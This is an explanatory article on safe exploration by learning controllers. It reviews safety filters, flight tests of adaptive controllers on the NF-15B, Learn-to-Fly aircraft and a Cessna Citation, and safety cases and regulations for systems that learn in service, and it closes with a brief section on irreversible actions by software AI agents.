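The algorithm explored without breaking a limit, but it relied on the generous assumptions that actions had no random effects and that the system could start its trials from any state. It also had to try every combination in its zone, which is possible for a small grid but not for an aircraft with eight state variables.

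### Wrong models and blind sensors

A filter checks the learning controller's commands against its own model and measurements, but nothing checks the model or the measurements unless the designer adds a separate check. In the barrier example, suppose wind that is missing from the model pushes the machine toward the limit at 0.1 per second. If the learning controller keeps commanding more speed, the machine will come to rest at x = 10.2, past the limit, even though the filter applies its rule correctly. Without the wind, a position sensor that reads 0.3 too low would let the machine reach 10.3. On the A320 that crashed near Perpignan, frozen sensors kept the protection system from acting.

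Sharing a model between the filter and the learner is particularly risky. Suppose that, at x = 9, the learning controller requests a command of 5, the filter reduces it to 0.5, and the machine moves at 0.5. If the learner records the command as 5, it will estimate the machine's response at a tenth of its true strength. A filter using this estimate would then permit a command of 5 at the same position, and the machine would approach the limit ten times faster than the rule allows. Recording the command that reached the machine prevents this error, an easy fix that designers can overlook.

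Unforeseen damage can also invalidate the backup controller. Adding thrust is a standard response to a loss of speed, but on El Al 1862 it helped roll the aircraft over. A backup that engineers had verified on an intact 747 could well have added thrust too.

### States with no safe action left

Every guarantee in this section assumes that the machine starts inside its safe set. An aircraft that loses two engines and part of a wing may be outside it immediately, and the filter can then only choose among bad commands. Safety limits can also conflict. Hobbs and colleagues describe an aircraft that is about to hit the ground and also about to enter forbidden airspace. A system that deals with the most urgent danger first will climb, which is usually the right choice even though the aircraft may enter the forbidden airspace.

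Even a good backup may be only temporary. A filter may classify circling at 260 knots as safe while an airliner's controller gathers data, but the aircraft will eventually run out of fuel. To land, it has to leave the conditions that the filter can certify. If the designer includes fuel among the limits, the safe set shrinks as the flight goes on.

### What the filter keeps the learner from finding out

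A barrier filter permits only small commands near the limit, and small commands reveal little about how the machine responds. In the example, the largest permitted command falls from 0.5 at x = 9 to 0.05 at x = 9.9. If the measurement noise stays the same, a command one tenth the size needs about 100 times as many measurements to estimate the response equally well. Learning is therefore slowest close to the limit, where an error in the model matters most.

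The system collects no data beyond the limit. If the designer set the limit at 10 and the machine would be safe up to 12, the filter will block every trial that could show this, and years of flawless operation won't reveal that the limit is too low. Engineers can raise it, but they need evidence from elsewhere, such as a wind tunnel or a test flight at a greater height with a crew that has agreed to the risk.

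## What happened when aircraft learned in flight?

Several research teams have tested learning controllers in flight, with a pilot on board or on the ground who could take over. These flights show how the controllers behave outside a simulator and how tightly the teams had to restrict them beforehand.

In 2023 machine-learning programs flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in mock dogfights against a crewed fighter, but they did not learn in flight. They had trained in simulators beforehand, and engineers changed them only on the ground, between flights, so the programs did not experiment on the aircraft to improve themselves. The same aircraft, under its earlier name VISTA, had carried a controller that did learn in the air. Snyder, Bacon and colleagues report in *Online Control Design for Learn-to-Fly* that this controller estimated the aircraft's responses during the flight and recomputed its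 commands from the estimates.

### An F-15 that learned from its errors

NASA's Intelligent Flight Control System project used a heavily modified F-15 with canards, small extra wings ahead of the main ones. At first the aircraft learned without acting on what it had learned. *Selected Flight Test Results for Online Learning Neural Network-Based Flight Control System* (Williams-Hayes, 2004) describes flights in summer 2003 in which an automatic manoeuvre moved the control surfaces at different frequencies for 15 seconds. A program estimated how the aircraft responded to each surface and to changes in its angle of attack. The computers recorded these estimates and radioed them to the ground, but did not pass them to the controller.

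Engineers had built the controller's original model from data for square engine nozzles, although the aircraft had round ones. The team discovered the error after flights in 1999 and deliberately left it for the program to find. In 2003 the program changed one important number, the effect of angle of attack on pitching, by more than half. Two manoeuvres gave almost the same correction, 0.0025 and 0.0024. The estimates of lift were less consistent, with corrections of 0.0017 and 0.0030 for the same number.

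Pilots' ordinary inputs provided poorer data because they moved several surfaces together, so the program could not easily separate each surface's effect. The team eventually cut the number of parameters to estimate from 26 to 13.

In 2006 the project let a different set of neural networks change the controls. The controller compared the aircraft's response with that of a reference model, an idealised aircraft with good handling. Three networks, for roll, pitch and yaw, then added corrections to its commands. By adjusting their internal weights, the networks could in effect change the controller's gains, retrim the aircraft, add a new response to angle of attack, or use one axis to compensate for another. Bosworth, in *Flight Results of the NF-15B Intelligent Flight Control System (IFCS) Aircraft*, gives the learning rule as

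rate of change of W = −G · (U_err · B + L · |U_err| · W)

where W is a weight, B the input it multiplies, and U_err the correction that the controller is making for its current error. G sets the speed of learning, and L the strength of the leakage toward zero. Engineers also fixed limits for the weights and set a dead zone at 120% of the errors seen in fairly aggressive flying without a failure.

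The networks learned from whatever errors the pilot's flying produced and added no probing signals of their own. Pilots sometimes flew extra pitch manoeuvres to speed up the learning.

### Limits on the F-15's networks

A single computer ran the networks, so one fault could have driven a control surface to its full deflection. The first safeguard was a set of limits on flight conditions. *Implementation of an Adaptive Controller System from Concept to Flight Test*, by Larson, Burken and colleagues, lists two such sets. The narrower set required an angle of attack between −4 and 12 degrees, a load between −1 and 2.1 g, a speed between Mach 0.55 and 0.95, and an altitude between 15,000 and 35,000 feet. If the aircraft crossed any limit, the flight computers disconnected the networks and returned to the conventional controller. Pilots could also disconnect the networks.

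In simulation, these limits took effect too late. After a sudden full nose-up command, the monitor disconnected the network at 6 g, but momentum carried the aircraft to about 10.5 g. The pilots had asked that no disconnection change the vertical load by more than 2 g.

The team therefore added a *floating limiter*, which monitors the network's command instead of the aircraft's response. The command can change as fast as necessary within a window that slowly follows it. If the command keeps moving quickly in one direction, it reaches the edge of the window, and the limiter slows it down and stops the network's learning. If the command stays at the edge for a tenth of a second in pitch, or a quarter of a second in roll or yaw, the limiter disconnects the network. With the limiter, the load in the simulated fault peaked at about 2.3 g.

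In simulations of the largest failures, the limiter sometimes disconnected the network almost as soon as a pilot would have switched it on, which was when the aircraft most needed large corrections.

Engineers also simulated a full-deflection fault at half-second intervals throughout each planned manoeuvre, so a 20-second manoeuvre took 40 runs. They did not fly any manoeuvre in which such a fault could load the structure beyond 80% of its design limit.

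### Did the networks make the F-15 easier to fly?

The aircraft's software simulated two kinds of damage. One made the canards respond wrongly to angle of attack, which reduced the aircraft's stability in pitch. The other froze the left stabilator, one half of the movable tailplane, so that pitch commands also rolled the aircraft. The team started with mild failures and worked up to more severe ones.

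Two pilots flew in formation and tracked another aircraft through a 3 g turn. They rated the handling on the Cooper-Harper scale, which runs from 1 (excellent) to 10 (uncontrollable). Bomben, Smolka and colleagues report mixed ratings in *Development and Flight Testing of a Neural Network Based Flight Control System*. With the canard failure, one pilot found that the networks removed a tendency to oscillate in formation. With the stabilator frozen, turning the networks on worsened the other pilot's rating for precise sideways control in formation to 7, because aggressive pitch corrections set off a sideways oscillation.

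Extra training manoeuvres did not always help either. They improved one pilot's rating for catching the target from 4 to 3 when the stabilator was frozen 4 degrees from its normal position, but worsened the same pilot's rating from 3 to 5 when it was 2 degrees off. Two pilots and a handful of flights are too few to show which effect is typical, but they show that a network can reduce the error it measures and still make the aircraft harder to fly.

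Later flights with more severe canard failures gave clearer results. Bosworth measured how much of its strength the pitch control loop could lose before the aircraft became unstable. Converted from decibels to percentages, the figures are:

| Canard setting (normal is 1) | Tolerable loss, networks off | Tolerable loss, networks on |
|---|---|---|
| −0.5 | 46% | 52% |
| −1.0 | 30% | 53% |
| −1.25 | 25% | 41% |
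| −1.5 | 18% | 44% |
| −1.75 | 7% | not flown |

The networks helped most when the failure was severe. However, the controller was still changing, so Bosworth calculated these figures by holding the weights at their average values during the test manoeuvre.

### Why the F-15 kept adapting

With the larger failures, the networks' weights kept changing during further manoeuvres. Ideally they would have settled once the networks had compensated for the failure.

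The stability test itself caused some of the largest changes in the networks. The pilot moved the stick back and forth faster and faster until the aircraft could no longer keep up. No controller could have removed the resulting error, but the networks still adapted to reduce it. When a pilot repeated this test at a canard setting of −1.5 without resetting the networks, one weight reached its limit.

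After the second test, the aircraft followed the reference model more closely, so it was flying better by the networks' measure. But the stronger corrections had reduced the safety margin at high frequencies, and further increases could eventually have made the structure vibrate. The networks did not measure this margin, so they could respond to its loss only after oscillations had begun. Bosworth notes that gusts or abrupt manoeuvres to avoid a collision might affect the weights similarly.

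Bosworth suggests including the stability margin in what the system learns from, and letting the reference model change too, so that a damaged aircraft does not have to reduce that margin to imitate a healthy one.

### Learn-to-Fly: building the model in the air

The F-15 started each flight with a controller that engineers had designed. NASA's Learn-to-Fly project, which reported its flights in 2018, tried to do without most of that preparation. Its aircraft started with only a rough estimate of their aerodynamics, then built a model during the flight and used it to adjust a control law.

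To supply the data, the system added small probing signals to several control surfaces at once. The signals were *orthogonal*, meaning the product of any two averages to zero over a full period. For example, the elevator might complete three cycles while the ailerons complete four. This lets the system tell which surface caused which part of the response, which it cannot do when a pilot moves the surfaces together.

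The system built its model by selecting terms from a list. For the rolling force on one aircraft, the list had 25 terms, including sideslip, roll rate and products such as sideslip times aileron angle. The system added new data 50 times a second, and five times a second it worked out which terms mattered and how large they were.

Snyder and colleagues ran into a familiar problem: good control made the data less informative, because the controller tended to cancel the probing signals. In simulations of a glider called Woodstock, the modelling program and the main controller each worked well alone, but together they made one or more control surfaces buzz. The estimated effects of some surfaces were wrong by 30% to 50%. Making the controller gentler did not fix the problem, but changing the list of terms available to the modelling program did. The engineers dropped a term based on the cube of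 the angle of attack and added several others. A system that can choose only from its designers' list may therefore learn badly even from informative data.

### One aircraft that coped and one that did not

The project flew two uncrewed subscale aircraft. The first, E1, was propeller-driven. A human pilot on the ground handled takeoff and landing and could regain direct control with a switch. E1's initial model came from a completely different aircraft of similar size.

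E1 was stable in its normal state, and the learned controller followed its waypoints well, even on an approach to a stall. One flight with a simpler controller went wrong after the engineers stopped the learning. The program had calculated its gains at half the intended speed, where the control surfaces have much less effect. It kept these gains as the aircraft accelerated, and the aircraft began an unstable rolling oscillation, so the ground pilot took over. The roll gain was 0.5, compared with 0.06 in an earlier run where learning had stopped at the right speed.

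Engineers then made E1 unstable by feeding its angle of attack to one half of the elevator, without giving the learning system any information about the change. In the more severe of two such flights, the nose swung up and down a couple of times before the system learned to hold it steady. For the first few seconds the controller was still using a model of a stable aircraft, so it had to be robust enough to tolerate that error until the estimates improved. The human pilot could barely control the same aircraft with full or nearly full stick movements. In another flight, the system also kept control when engineers removed most of the aircraft's natural resistance to rolling.

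Woodstock did much worse. A balloon carried it up and released it, so it had to fly under its own control from the first moment. Both of its flights ended out of control:

- On the first, the controller commanded the nose up immediately after release. The movable tail rose, struck the balloon's support structure and stopped working. The glider spiralled to the ground upside down.
- On the second, the glider cleared the balloon and began to recover, but the edge of the test range forced it to turn before it had learned to control itself. It stalled and began to spiral. A faulty altimeter then switched on a mode meant for landing, which raised the nose and kept the wing stalled.

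A better learning algorithm might not have saved either flight, since the first had no room for a wrong initial movement and the second had no time to learn before turning. E1 took off under a human pilot and began learning at a safe height, and the pilot could take it out of the experiment at any time. Snyder and colleagues still judge the concept feasible because of E1's success, but suggest adding a program that would let an aircraft learn enough before it has to navigate.

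### A crewed aircraft that started with no model

The German Aerospace Center (DLR) and Delft University of Technology tested a learning controller on a Cessna Citation II, a crewed business jet, in November 2022 and August 2023. *Flight Testing Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control Laws* (Konatala, Milz and colleagues, 2024) describes these as the first flight tests of an automatic flight controller that used online reinforcement learning on this class of aircraft.

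The controller started every trial without a model and kept nothing from earlier trials. For the first 20 to 25 seconds it moved the control surfaces in a fixed pattern and recorded the response. From this it estimated two sets of numbers, F and G, in the equation

next change in state = F × (last change in state) + G × (change in controls)

F describes how a motion continues by itself, and G describes how the controls affect it. The controller then learned a formula that predicted, from any state, the total of future error in following commands and effort in moving the controls. At each step it chose the change in controls with the lowest predicted total. A computer generated its commands, which were target pitch or roll rates, and the controller did not receive them in advance.

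The estimates gave recent data more weight. Konatala, Müller and colleagues (2024), in *Verification & Validation (V&V) of Reinforcement Learning based Online Adaptive Flight Control*, list a typical setting for pitch that multiplies each measurement's weight by 0.99593 at every step. The model updated 1,000 times a second, so with this setting a measurement from one second ago counts for less than 2% as much as a new one. This short memory lets the model change quickly but also makes it sensitive to noise. The model also needs new information constantly, so the team added a small sine wave to the commands to provide persistent excitation.

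The team limited the controller to moving the aircraft in pitch or in roll, never both, while the other control surfaces stayed at their normal settings. Trials took place in airspace agreed with the pilots beforehand, at about 2,000 to 3,650 metres, and started at 91 to 106 metres per second. The team chose commands that would keep the speed nearly constant, because the controller did not account for speed or altitude. Including them would have required more computation and exploration.

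Engineers on board could engage, disengage or reset the controller from one laptop. Another laptop showed live data, including a comparison of the model's predictions with the aircraft's motion, so that engineers could step in if the model became unreliable. The team had also tested the parts in stages, first flying with only the model learning, then adding the cost formula, and finally letting the controller fly the aircraft.

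### Why five of the 21 trials failed

In its first form, the controller learned a model, froze it, learned the cost formula, froze that too, and then flew. In the later form, it continued to update everything while flying. The results differed sharply:

| Method | Axis | Trials | Failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learn, then freeze | pitch | 7 | 2 |
| Learn, then freeze | roll | 3 | 3 |
| Keep learning | pitch | 3 | 0 |
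| Keep learning | roll | 8 | 0 |

In both pitch failures, the model had the wrong sign for the elevator's effect. The estimates had not settled when the learning phase ended and the controller froze them. The controller then began by moving the elevator the wrong way, and the aircraft left its normal flight condition. Two other trials on the same day, at similar speeds and almost the same height, succeeded. Because the estimates were still fluctuating, whether the model was right depended heavily on when the controller froze them.

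Konatala and colleagues suspect sensor noise and delays. The aircraft's rotation rates reached the computer after about 15 milliseconds, but the angle of attack took 100 milliseconds. At 1,000 updates a second, the learner could therefore match an elevator movement with an angle of attack from 100 steps earlier. They suggest updating the model less often, or penalising estimates with the wrong sign. The penalty would require knowing the correct sign in advance, which is almost certainly possible for an intact Citation, but severe damage might make that knowledge wrong.

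The roll failures began with the learning manoeuvre. The team had used a pattern called 3-2-1-1, in which a control surface moves one way for three units of time, the other way for two, and then back and forth for one unit each. It works well with the elevator, since the aircraft is stable in pitch. But an aileron produces a continuing roll. If the roll rate simply followed the aileron, the aircraft would end with

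3 − 2 + 1 − 1 = 1

unit of bank that nothing had removed. At 5 degrees of roll per unit of time, that would be a bank of 5 degrees. The Citation does not level its own wings after such a disturbance, and slowly banks further. In November 2022 it had moved away from level flight before the controller had learned enough to correct it.

For the August 2023 testing, the team replaced the pattern with doublets, which are equal movements to each side that add up to zero. They also shortened the learning phases so that the aircraft had less time to drift. It stayed level through the first phase, but the second was now too short for the cost formula to settle, so the controller froze a poor formula and steered the aircraft away from level flight.

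More learning time would have let the aircraft drift further, while less time gave worse estimates. Continuous learning avoided this tradeoff because the controller could start flying with imperfect estimates and improve them as it went. All 11 trials with this method succeeded.

The comparison is somewhat unfair to the first method, because every continuous trial came later, after the team had learned from the failures. Eleven successes are also limited evidence. A controller with a true failure rate of 24% would have about a 5% chance of succeeding 11 times in a row. The trials also succeeded without a correct model. The estimates of G continued to vary a lot, but the controller compensated for the errors.

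### Changing the aircraft during a trial

Five of the August trials tested whether the controller could adapt to different aircraft configurations. Two used the normal configuration, one had the landing gear down, and two had the flaps extended, to 15 and 40 degrees. The controller followed its roll commands each time, though with some oscillation at 40 degrees. The numbers it learned for the cost formula differed most between the normal configuration and the 40-degree setting, which suggests that it was adapting to the aircraft rather than applying one robust rule.

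The pilots changed the configuration and steadied the aircraft before each trial, so the trials tested whether the controller could learn to fly each configuration from scratch. This is easier than coping with a change in the middle of a manoeuvre.

A third series, in December 2023, included that harder test. In six of its 15 trials, the configuration changed while the controller was flying and learning. The controller succeeded when the landing gear came down and went up again, and in all three trials in which the flaps moved to 15 degrees and back. It failed in both trials in which the flaps continued to 40 degrees. These were the largest changes the team tried in flight, and the closest the Citation came to the kind of sudden change that damage might cause. Konatala and colleagues still count the requirement to adapt to different configurations as met, which seems generous.

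None of the Citation trials involved a real failure or took the aircraft near the edge of its flight envelope. The team did not test the controller against its own requirements for turbulence, engine failure or handling by a human pilot. In simulation, they searched for the most troublesome combination of errors, but they varied the effectiveness of the control surfaces by only 10% either way, and a damaged elevator could lose far more than that.

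The method also assumes that the aircraft can fly without correction while the controller learns. For the first 20 seconds, the control surfaces follow a fixed pattern regardless of what the aircraft does. An intact Citation tolerates this, but if damage made a disturbance in pitch double every two seconds, the disturbance would grow about a thousandfold in that time. The controller would then have to start from a guess and correct the aircraft while learning, as E1's did. Konatala and colleagues propose introducing an engine failure or a stuck control surface in flight to test directly whether their controller can recover.

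## How do safety cases and regulators limit learning in service?

The learning controller on the Citation flew with engineers at laptops, pilots ready to take over and airspace agreed beforehand. An airline cannot arrange this for every flight, so designers have to give convincing reasons why a controller will be safe before it may learn in ordinary service.

Engineers call such an argument a *safety case*. Diemert and Weber use a standard definition: a reasoned argument, backed by evidence, that a system will operate as intended for a defined application in a defined environment. A safety case is often structured as a tree, with the main claim at the top, smaller claims below it, and test results and analyses at the bottom. ISO 26262, the international safety standard for car electronics, requires one.

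Learning in service undermines both the evidence in a safety case and its definition of the environment. Once the controller changes, the tests done before approval no longer describe the controller in use. The usual reason for letting it change is that the environment may differ from the one its designers defined.

### Four types of adaptation

Diemert and Weber sort adaptations by how much of the safety case engineers can complete before the system goes into use. Their example is a water heater in which one part controls the heating element and another retunes that controller so the water reaches a new, higher temperature setting within 60 seconds. The hazard is water leaving the heater at more than 90°C for longer than two seconds.

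| Type | The heater's version | What the safety case has to show |
|---|---|---|
| 0: adaptation cannot affect safety | A separate monitor closes a valve and cuts the power within two seconds if the water exceeds 90°C | The monitor is reliable, and no adaptation can interfere with it |
| I: every option is safe everywhere | The heater chooses among ten settings that engineers have analysed and simulated | Each setting is safe in all permitted conditions, the heater uses no others, and switching is safe |
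| II: every option is safe under stated conditions | One of the ten settings is aggressive and suits only fast-flowing water below 2°C | As for Type I, but with current evidence that the conditions hold, and protection in case they stop holding |
| III: engineers cannot define the options beforehand | The heater rewrites the neural network that controls it | The procedure for judging new networks is suitable, the heater rejects those that fail, and it responds to warning signs |

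Engineers finish the safety case for Types 0 and I before the heater goes into use, but with Type II, part of the safety case changes during operation. The heater starts on a conservative setting and measures the incoming water for a long time. Once the statistics show with high confidence that the water is consistently cold and fast-flowing, the heater switches to the aggressive setting and records the new restriction in its own safety case.

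Under the 2022 definition, each Type II switch could only tighten the restrictions, so a heater that had adapted to winter could not return to its conservative setting in spring. *Hazard Analysis for Self-Adaptive Systems Using System-Theoretic Process Analysis* (Diemert and Weber, 2023) dropped this requirement, so a system may now return to an earlier setting if the conditions for that setting hold.

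A Type III heater tests each candidate network in a set of simulations. If the network passes, the heater installs it and counts the seconds the water spends within 5% of the temperature limit. If the total exceeds, say, 60 seconds in an hour, the heater resets its controller. This would catch a network that gradually runs too hot, but probably not one that fails suddenly. Water that warms by 1°C per second takes 4.5 seconds to go from 85.5°C to 90°C, and the hazard occurs two seconds later, when the counter is still far below 60. Diemert and Weber write that they would probably recommend a separate monitor for a real heater.

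A learning program that only chooses among ten Type I settings cannot choose an unsafe one, though it may choose a slow one. Learning therefore does not by itself determine the type.

### Where would an exploratory trial fall?

Diemert and Weber classify configuration changes rather than single commands, but their test can be extended to trials. A trial's type then depends mostly on what engineers can show beforehand.

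A trial behind a safety filter is Type 0 if nothing the learner does can affect the filter, so a trial whose filter shares the learner's model would not qualify. A one-degree elevator movement is Type I if engineers have shown that it is harmless everywhere in the flight envelope, and Type II if it is harmless only above a certain height.

The quadrotor that tuned itself with SafeOpt falls under Type III because its designers had listed the possible gains in advance but did not know which were safe.

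Slowing a damaged airliner to 240 knots is a much harder Type III case. The water heater can try a new network in simulation because its tank and heating element are still the ones its engineers modelled. A simulation of the damaged aircraft would need the information that the trial is meant to provide. The safety case can still cover the height at which the controller starts the trial, how quickly it slows the aircraft, which warning makes it stop the trial, and how it recovers. But nobody can establish beforehand that the aircraft will fly at 240 knots.

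### Deciding in advance what may change

Designers can simplify the safety argument by restricting what the system may change. In Diemert and Weber's scheme, the managing part can adjust only the settings that the managed part makes available. An engineer might make three gains available, fix a range for each, and forbid combinations in which two are high at once.

The managing part also needs a hazard analysis. Diemert and Weber (2023) point out that earlier methods looked for causes of accidents only in the managed part. A car's brake controller can follow its settings exactly and still brake too weakly because the managing part has set it for the wrong conditions. They therefore adapt a method of Leveson's in which analysts check whether each control action could be dangerous if taken, omitted, taken too early or too late, or stopped too soon. They apply the adapted method to three systems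 from the literature.

Whether a change is safe may depend on the situation. In Fraunhofer's *Adaptive Safety Control* (2023), the safety engineer Mario Trapp describes a driverless shuttle that, above 5 km/h, stops as soon as a pedestrian gets too close. In a crowd, this rule would keep it from setting off again, so from a standstill it instead monitors whether people are paying attention and moves slowly into the gaps they leave. The shuttle chooses between the two rules, but engineers have decided beforehand that both are acceptably safe. Trapp thinks engineers should keep making the decisions about acceptable risk, and he knows of no current system that makes them itself.

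Kreutz, Weiss and Trapp (2025), in *Modeling Safe Adaptation Spaces for Self-Adaptive Systems Using Contextual Safety Concept Trees*, extend this idea to a range of possible changes. Engineers draw up a tree that links safety measures to the contexts that require them, and assess it at design time. During operation, the system uses its observations to work out which adaptations are currently safe. Because sensors may describe the context only vaguely, the method uses fuzzy logic, in which a statement such as "the floor is slippery" can be partly true. The system can explore within the set of safe adaptations without further restrictions.

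Kreutz and colleagues applied the method to mobile robots in a case study. The method suits exploration well because the learner does not have to justify each trial separately. However, engineers have to anticipate the relevant contexts when they build the tree, and nobody had anticipated the damage to El Al Flight 1862.

### An engine controller that may relax its limits

Sometimes the limits have to change too. In a surge, air pulses through a jet engine so violently that the engine can lose thrust or destroy itself. Engineers keep the engine a certain distance from this condition, called the surge margin. Kurd and Kelly had earlier designed a neural network for engine control that could learn in service only within fixed bounds they derived from a hazard analysis.

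Kurd, Kelly and colleagues argue in *Establishing a Framework for Dynamic Risk Management in 'Intelligent' Aero-Engine Control* that such bounds can become invalid in an emergency. In their example, the normal safety objectives include a surge margin of 6.6% and a turbine blade temperature of 813°C. If the aircraft is about to collide with something, it needs all the thrust the engine can produce. The objectives then become a surge margin of 1% and a blade temperature of 1,730°C, since damage to the engine is the smaller risk.

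Their framework would make such changes during flight:

1. The system estimates present and future risks, ranks them, and derives a set of limits for the current situation.
2. A search algorithm looks for controller settings that satisfy these limits, starting from stored solutions to similar situations.
3. The system tries each candidate on a detailed model of the engine and rejects any that the model predicts to be too risky.
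4. It changes over to the new settings smoothly, because a sudden movement of the engine's nozzle, for example, could itself cause a failure.

Each set of limits has an expiry time, and the system must plan again if conditions change before then. The system explores mostly in the model, where a failed candidate does no damage.

Kurd and colleagues' framework is meant for unexpected conditions that analysts can still consider in advance, such as overheated blades in a well-maintained engine. It relies heavily on the engine model, and even minute changes in the engine can make that model much less accurate. One remedy they suggest is to keep correcting the model by machine learning, but then the check on the learning controller also depends on learning. The framework is a concept, which they illustrate with a computer model of a Rolls-Royce engine, and they list automated policy generation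 and accurate modelling among the unsolved problems.

### Aviation rules in late 2026

The FAA's July 2024 *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* distinguishes *learned* AI, which engineers train beforehand and then freeze, from *learning* AI, which continues to change in operation. A manufacturer may use data from service to train a new version of a learned system, but each version must go through safety assurance before it flies.

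The FAA considers it impossible to qualify every version of a learning AI, so the assurance has to cover the learning process itself. The agency thinks this may require new regulations, for instance on active monitoring or repeated certification. It gave this work a lower priority and expected it to remain at the "discovery" stage for more than three years, until at least the second half of 2027.

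Even AI that stops learning before deployment is difficult to certify. Normally a designer can trace each detail of the software back to a requirement, but nobody can do this for the thousands of weights in a neural network. The FAA estimated that methods for highly critical learned systems might be possible in three to five years. In the meantime it wants companies to gain experience where less is at stake, such as on small drones and experimental aircraft.

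The roadmap also lists research questions about run-time assurance, including why, if designers can guarantee that the second controller is safe, they use it only as a backup. The usual answer is that the backup can do less than the main controller.

Konatala and colleagues report that, as of 2024, the FAA had not certified any adaptive flight control system for use in US national airspace. They mention missing specifications, difficulty proving stability, a lack of effective monitoring tools, and programs whose behaviour is not fully repeatable. Given the FAA's timetable, it is unlikely to have approved such a system since.

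Europe is still preparing its rules. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published its first proposed AI regulations in November 2025. They cover systems that assist people (Level 1) or work with them (Level 2), and include supervised and unsupervised learning, according to Aviación al Día's *EASA publishes its first regulatory proposal on artificial intelligence in aviation* (2025). Public comments closed in March 2026, and in September the agency had not yet responded, as Ryan reported in *EASA Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit* (2026). A second proposal will apply the general standards to particular areas of aviation.

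EASA's guidance has changed faster than its regulations. Konatala and colleagues noted in 2024 that the guidance left out systems as autonomous as their own. In June 2026, the agency extended its concept paper to reinforcement learning and to Level 3, or advanced automation, in which the human user may be absent. This makes the guidance more relevant to controllers like the Citation's. But covering reinforcement learning does not mean allowing learning in flight, because a program can be trained this way in a simulator and then fly with its learning switched off.

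### Approving a change before it happens

Since December 2022, US law has expressly allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve some changes to a medical device in advance, by approving a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. In its guidance for AI-enabled devices, finalised in December 2024, the FDA asks for a description of the planned modifications, a protocol for developing, testing and installing them, and an assessment of their benefits and risks. A manufacturer that follows the plan does not need a new submission for each change. The plan can include updates that the software makes automatically.

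Suppose an insulin pump may adjust one dosing constant by up to 10% to suit its user. If the manufacturer has shown that every value in this range is safe for every permitted user, the adjustment resembles a Type I adaptation. If the plan instead specifies a test that each new value must pass, the adjustment is closer to Type III, and its safety depends on how good the test is. In either case, a dose that the pump gives partly to gather information must be safe for the patient who receives it.

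The European Union's AI Act contains a similar provision. After a substantial modification, a high-risk system normally needs a new conformity assessment, which checks that the system meets the law's requirements. Article 43 of the Act, as published in 2024, makes an exception for systems that continue to learn. A change does not count as substantial if the provider had already determined it at the time of the first assessment and described it in the technical documentation.

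Another problem of learning in service is that a system's outputs can influence the data it later learns from. Article 15 requires providers to eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs will distort later inputs. A safety filter with too strict a limit has a similar effect, because it blocks the trials that could correct the limit.

These provisions do not yet bind anyone. The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for high-risk systems. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline last updated in October 2026, lists the new start dates as 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products under Annex I. The rules were postponed partly because the technical standards were late. By October 2026, only one harmonised standard for high-risk systems, on quality management, had appeared.

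The Act affects aviation partly through Article 108, under which EU aviation rules must take the Act's high-risk requirements into account. EASA made its proposal in response to that article.

Advance approval works best for changes that a manufacturer can describe precisely. When a controller adapts to unforeseen damage, its designers can specify the learning method but not what the controller will learn. Regulators could perhaps accept a description of the method and its limits as a predetermined change, but they would be approving it without knowing the results.

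### How learning outruns its evidence

Freezing a controller makes it easier to inspect and also has a statistical advantage. If 100 aircraft use identical software and each flies ten hours a day, in a year they accumulate 365,000 hours of evidence about one controller. If the controller never fails in that time, engineers can be 95% confident that it fails less than about once in 122,000 hours. If each aircraft had instead learned its own controller at the start of the year and then stopped learning, there would be only 3,650 hours of evidence about each, and the same calculation would give once in about 1,200 hours. If a controller changes on every flight, there is even less evidence about each version. Engineers can still pool the data if they show that all the versions share the same limits, which is why so many designs fix those limits in advance.

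But a frozen controller cannot adapt to unforeseen situations. The FAA's *Safety Framework for Aircraft Automation* (2025) acknowledges that aircraft occasionally encounter situations their designers did not consider, and that the pilot must then manage with whatever capabilities are available. Current rules therefore leave adaptation in flight to the pilot, who has to explore after unforeseen damage. A learning controller may do better, as one did on NASA's deliberately destabilised E1.

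A controller that learns all the time could also cause accidents on ordinary flights. Suppose that in every 20 million flights, it saves one that a pilot would have lost. It then does more good than harm only if it causes fewer than one accident per 20 million flights. To show this with 95% confidence from flight experience alone, airlines would need about 60 million flights in which the controller caused no accidents.

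Designers could reduce the testing needed by letting the controller act only after the aircraft has detected damage. If false alarms occur on one flight in 100,000, and the controller then causes an accident one time in 1,000, it will cause an accident on about one undamaged flight in 100 million. Engineers could check the first figure with about 300,000 flights without a false alarm, and the second with about 3,000 successful trials in realistic conditions. The damage detector then becomes safety-critical too, because it can miss real damage or report damage that isn't there. On the X-15, a circuit for detecting failed sensors switched off the yaw damper during the spin because it wrongly classified a correct gyroscope reading as a failure.

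## Does the problem arise for AI agents that act on real computer systems?

The learning systems in the previous sections control physical machines, but many AI agents act only on software. Such an agent is a language model connected to tools that let it open web pages, edit files, run programs, send messages and spend money. Its failed trials can do harm too, for example by deleting the only copy of a file or sending the police a false report.

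*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei and colleagues, 2016) listed safe exploration among the problems of learning agents and called it arguably the most studied of them. It described the problem much as control engineers do. To learn, an agent sometimes has to take actions whose consequences it doesn't understand well.

Amodei and colleagues added that exploring by a consistent plan could do more harm than acting at random, since a bad plan may be more insidious than a few random actions. They also thought that a little knowledge is often enough to predict which actions are dangerous. For example, someone who wants to learn about tigers needs to know very little about them to see that buying a book is safer than buying a tiger.

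At the time, designers mostly programmed the protection by hand, for example by making a helicopter climb whenever it got too close to the ground. This works if only a few things can go wrong and the designers know them all. Amodei and colleagues doubted that anyone could list every possible failure for an agent that runs a power grid.

### What has changed since 2016

Learning agents in 2016 usually started with no knowledge of the world. A language model's training text describes many dangers, so the model can usually predict that deleting a customer database would cause harm. Its parameters also normally stay fixed while it works, and any information it gains during a task stays in the text of that task.

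Agents still explore. Developers train them partly by reinforcement learning, and agents also search for solutions while they work. *Planarian* (2026), which describes a way to save an agent's state, notes that agents often solve hard tasks by trying alternative plans and learning from the failures.

### Actions that nobody can take back

A chatbot's wrong answer does nothing until a reader acts on it. *Designing for Doubt* (2026) contrasts this with an agent's wrong action, whose effects last beyond the conversation. An early mistake can also limit which corrections are possible later, and the user may never see the agent decide to go ahead.

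*Revisable by Design* (2026) divides an agent's state into what the agent knows and what it has changed in the world. The agent's knowledge is only data, so a program can always restore it by cutting the record back to an earlier point. Whether a change in the world can be undone depends on the action. An action *a* is reversible if another action *a*⁻¹ can follow it and return the world to its earlier state. Creating an empty folder is reversible. Sending an email is not, because a later apology does not make the recipient forget the first message. Deleting the only copy of a file is also irreversible and is therefore a small trap.

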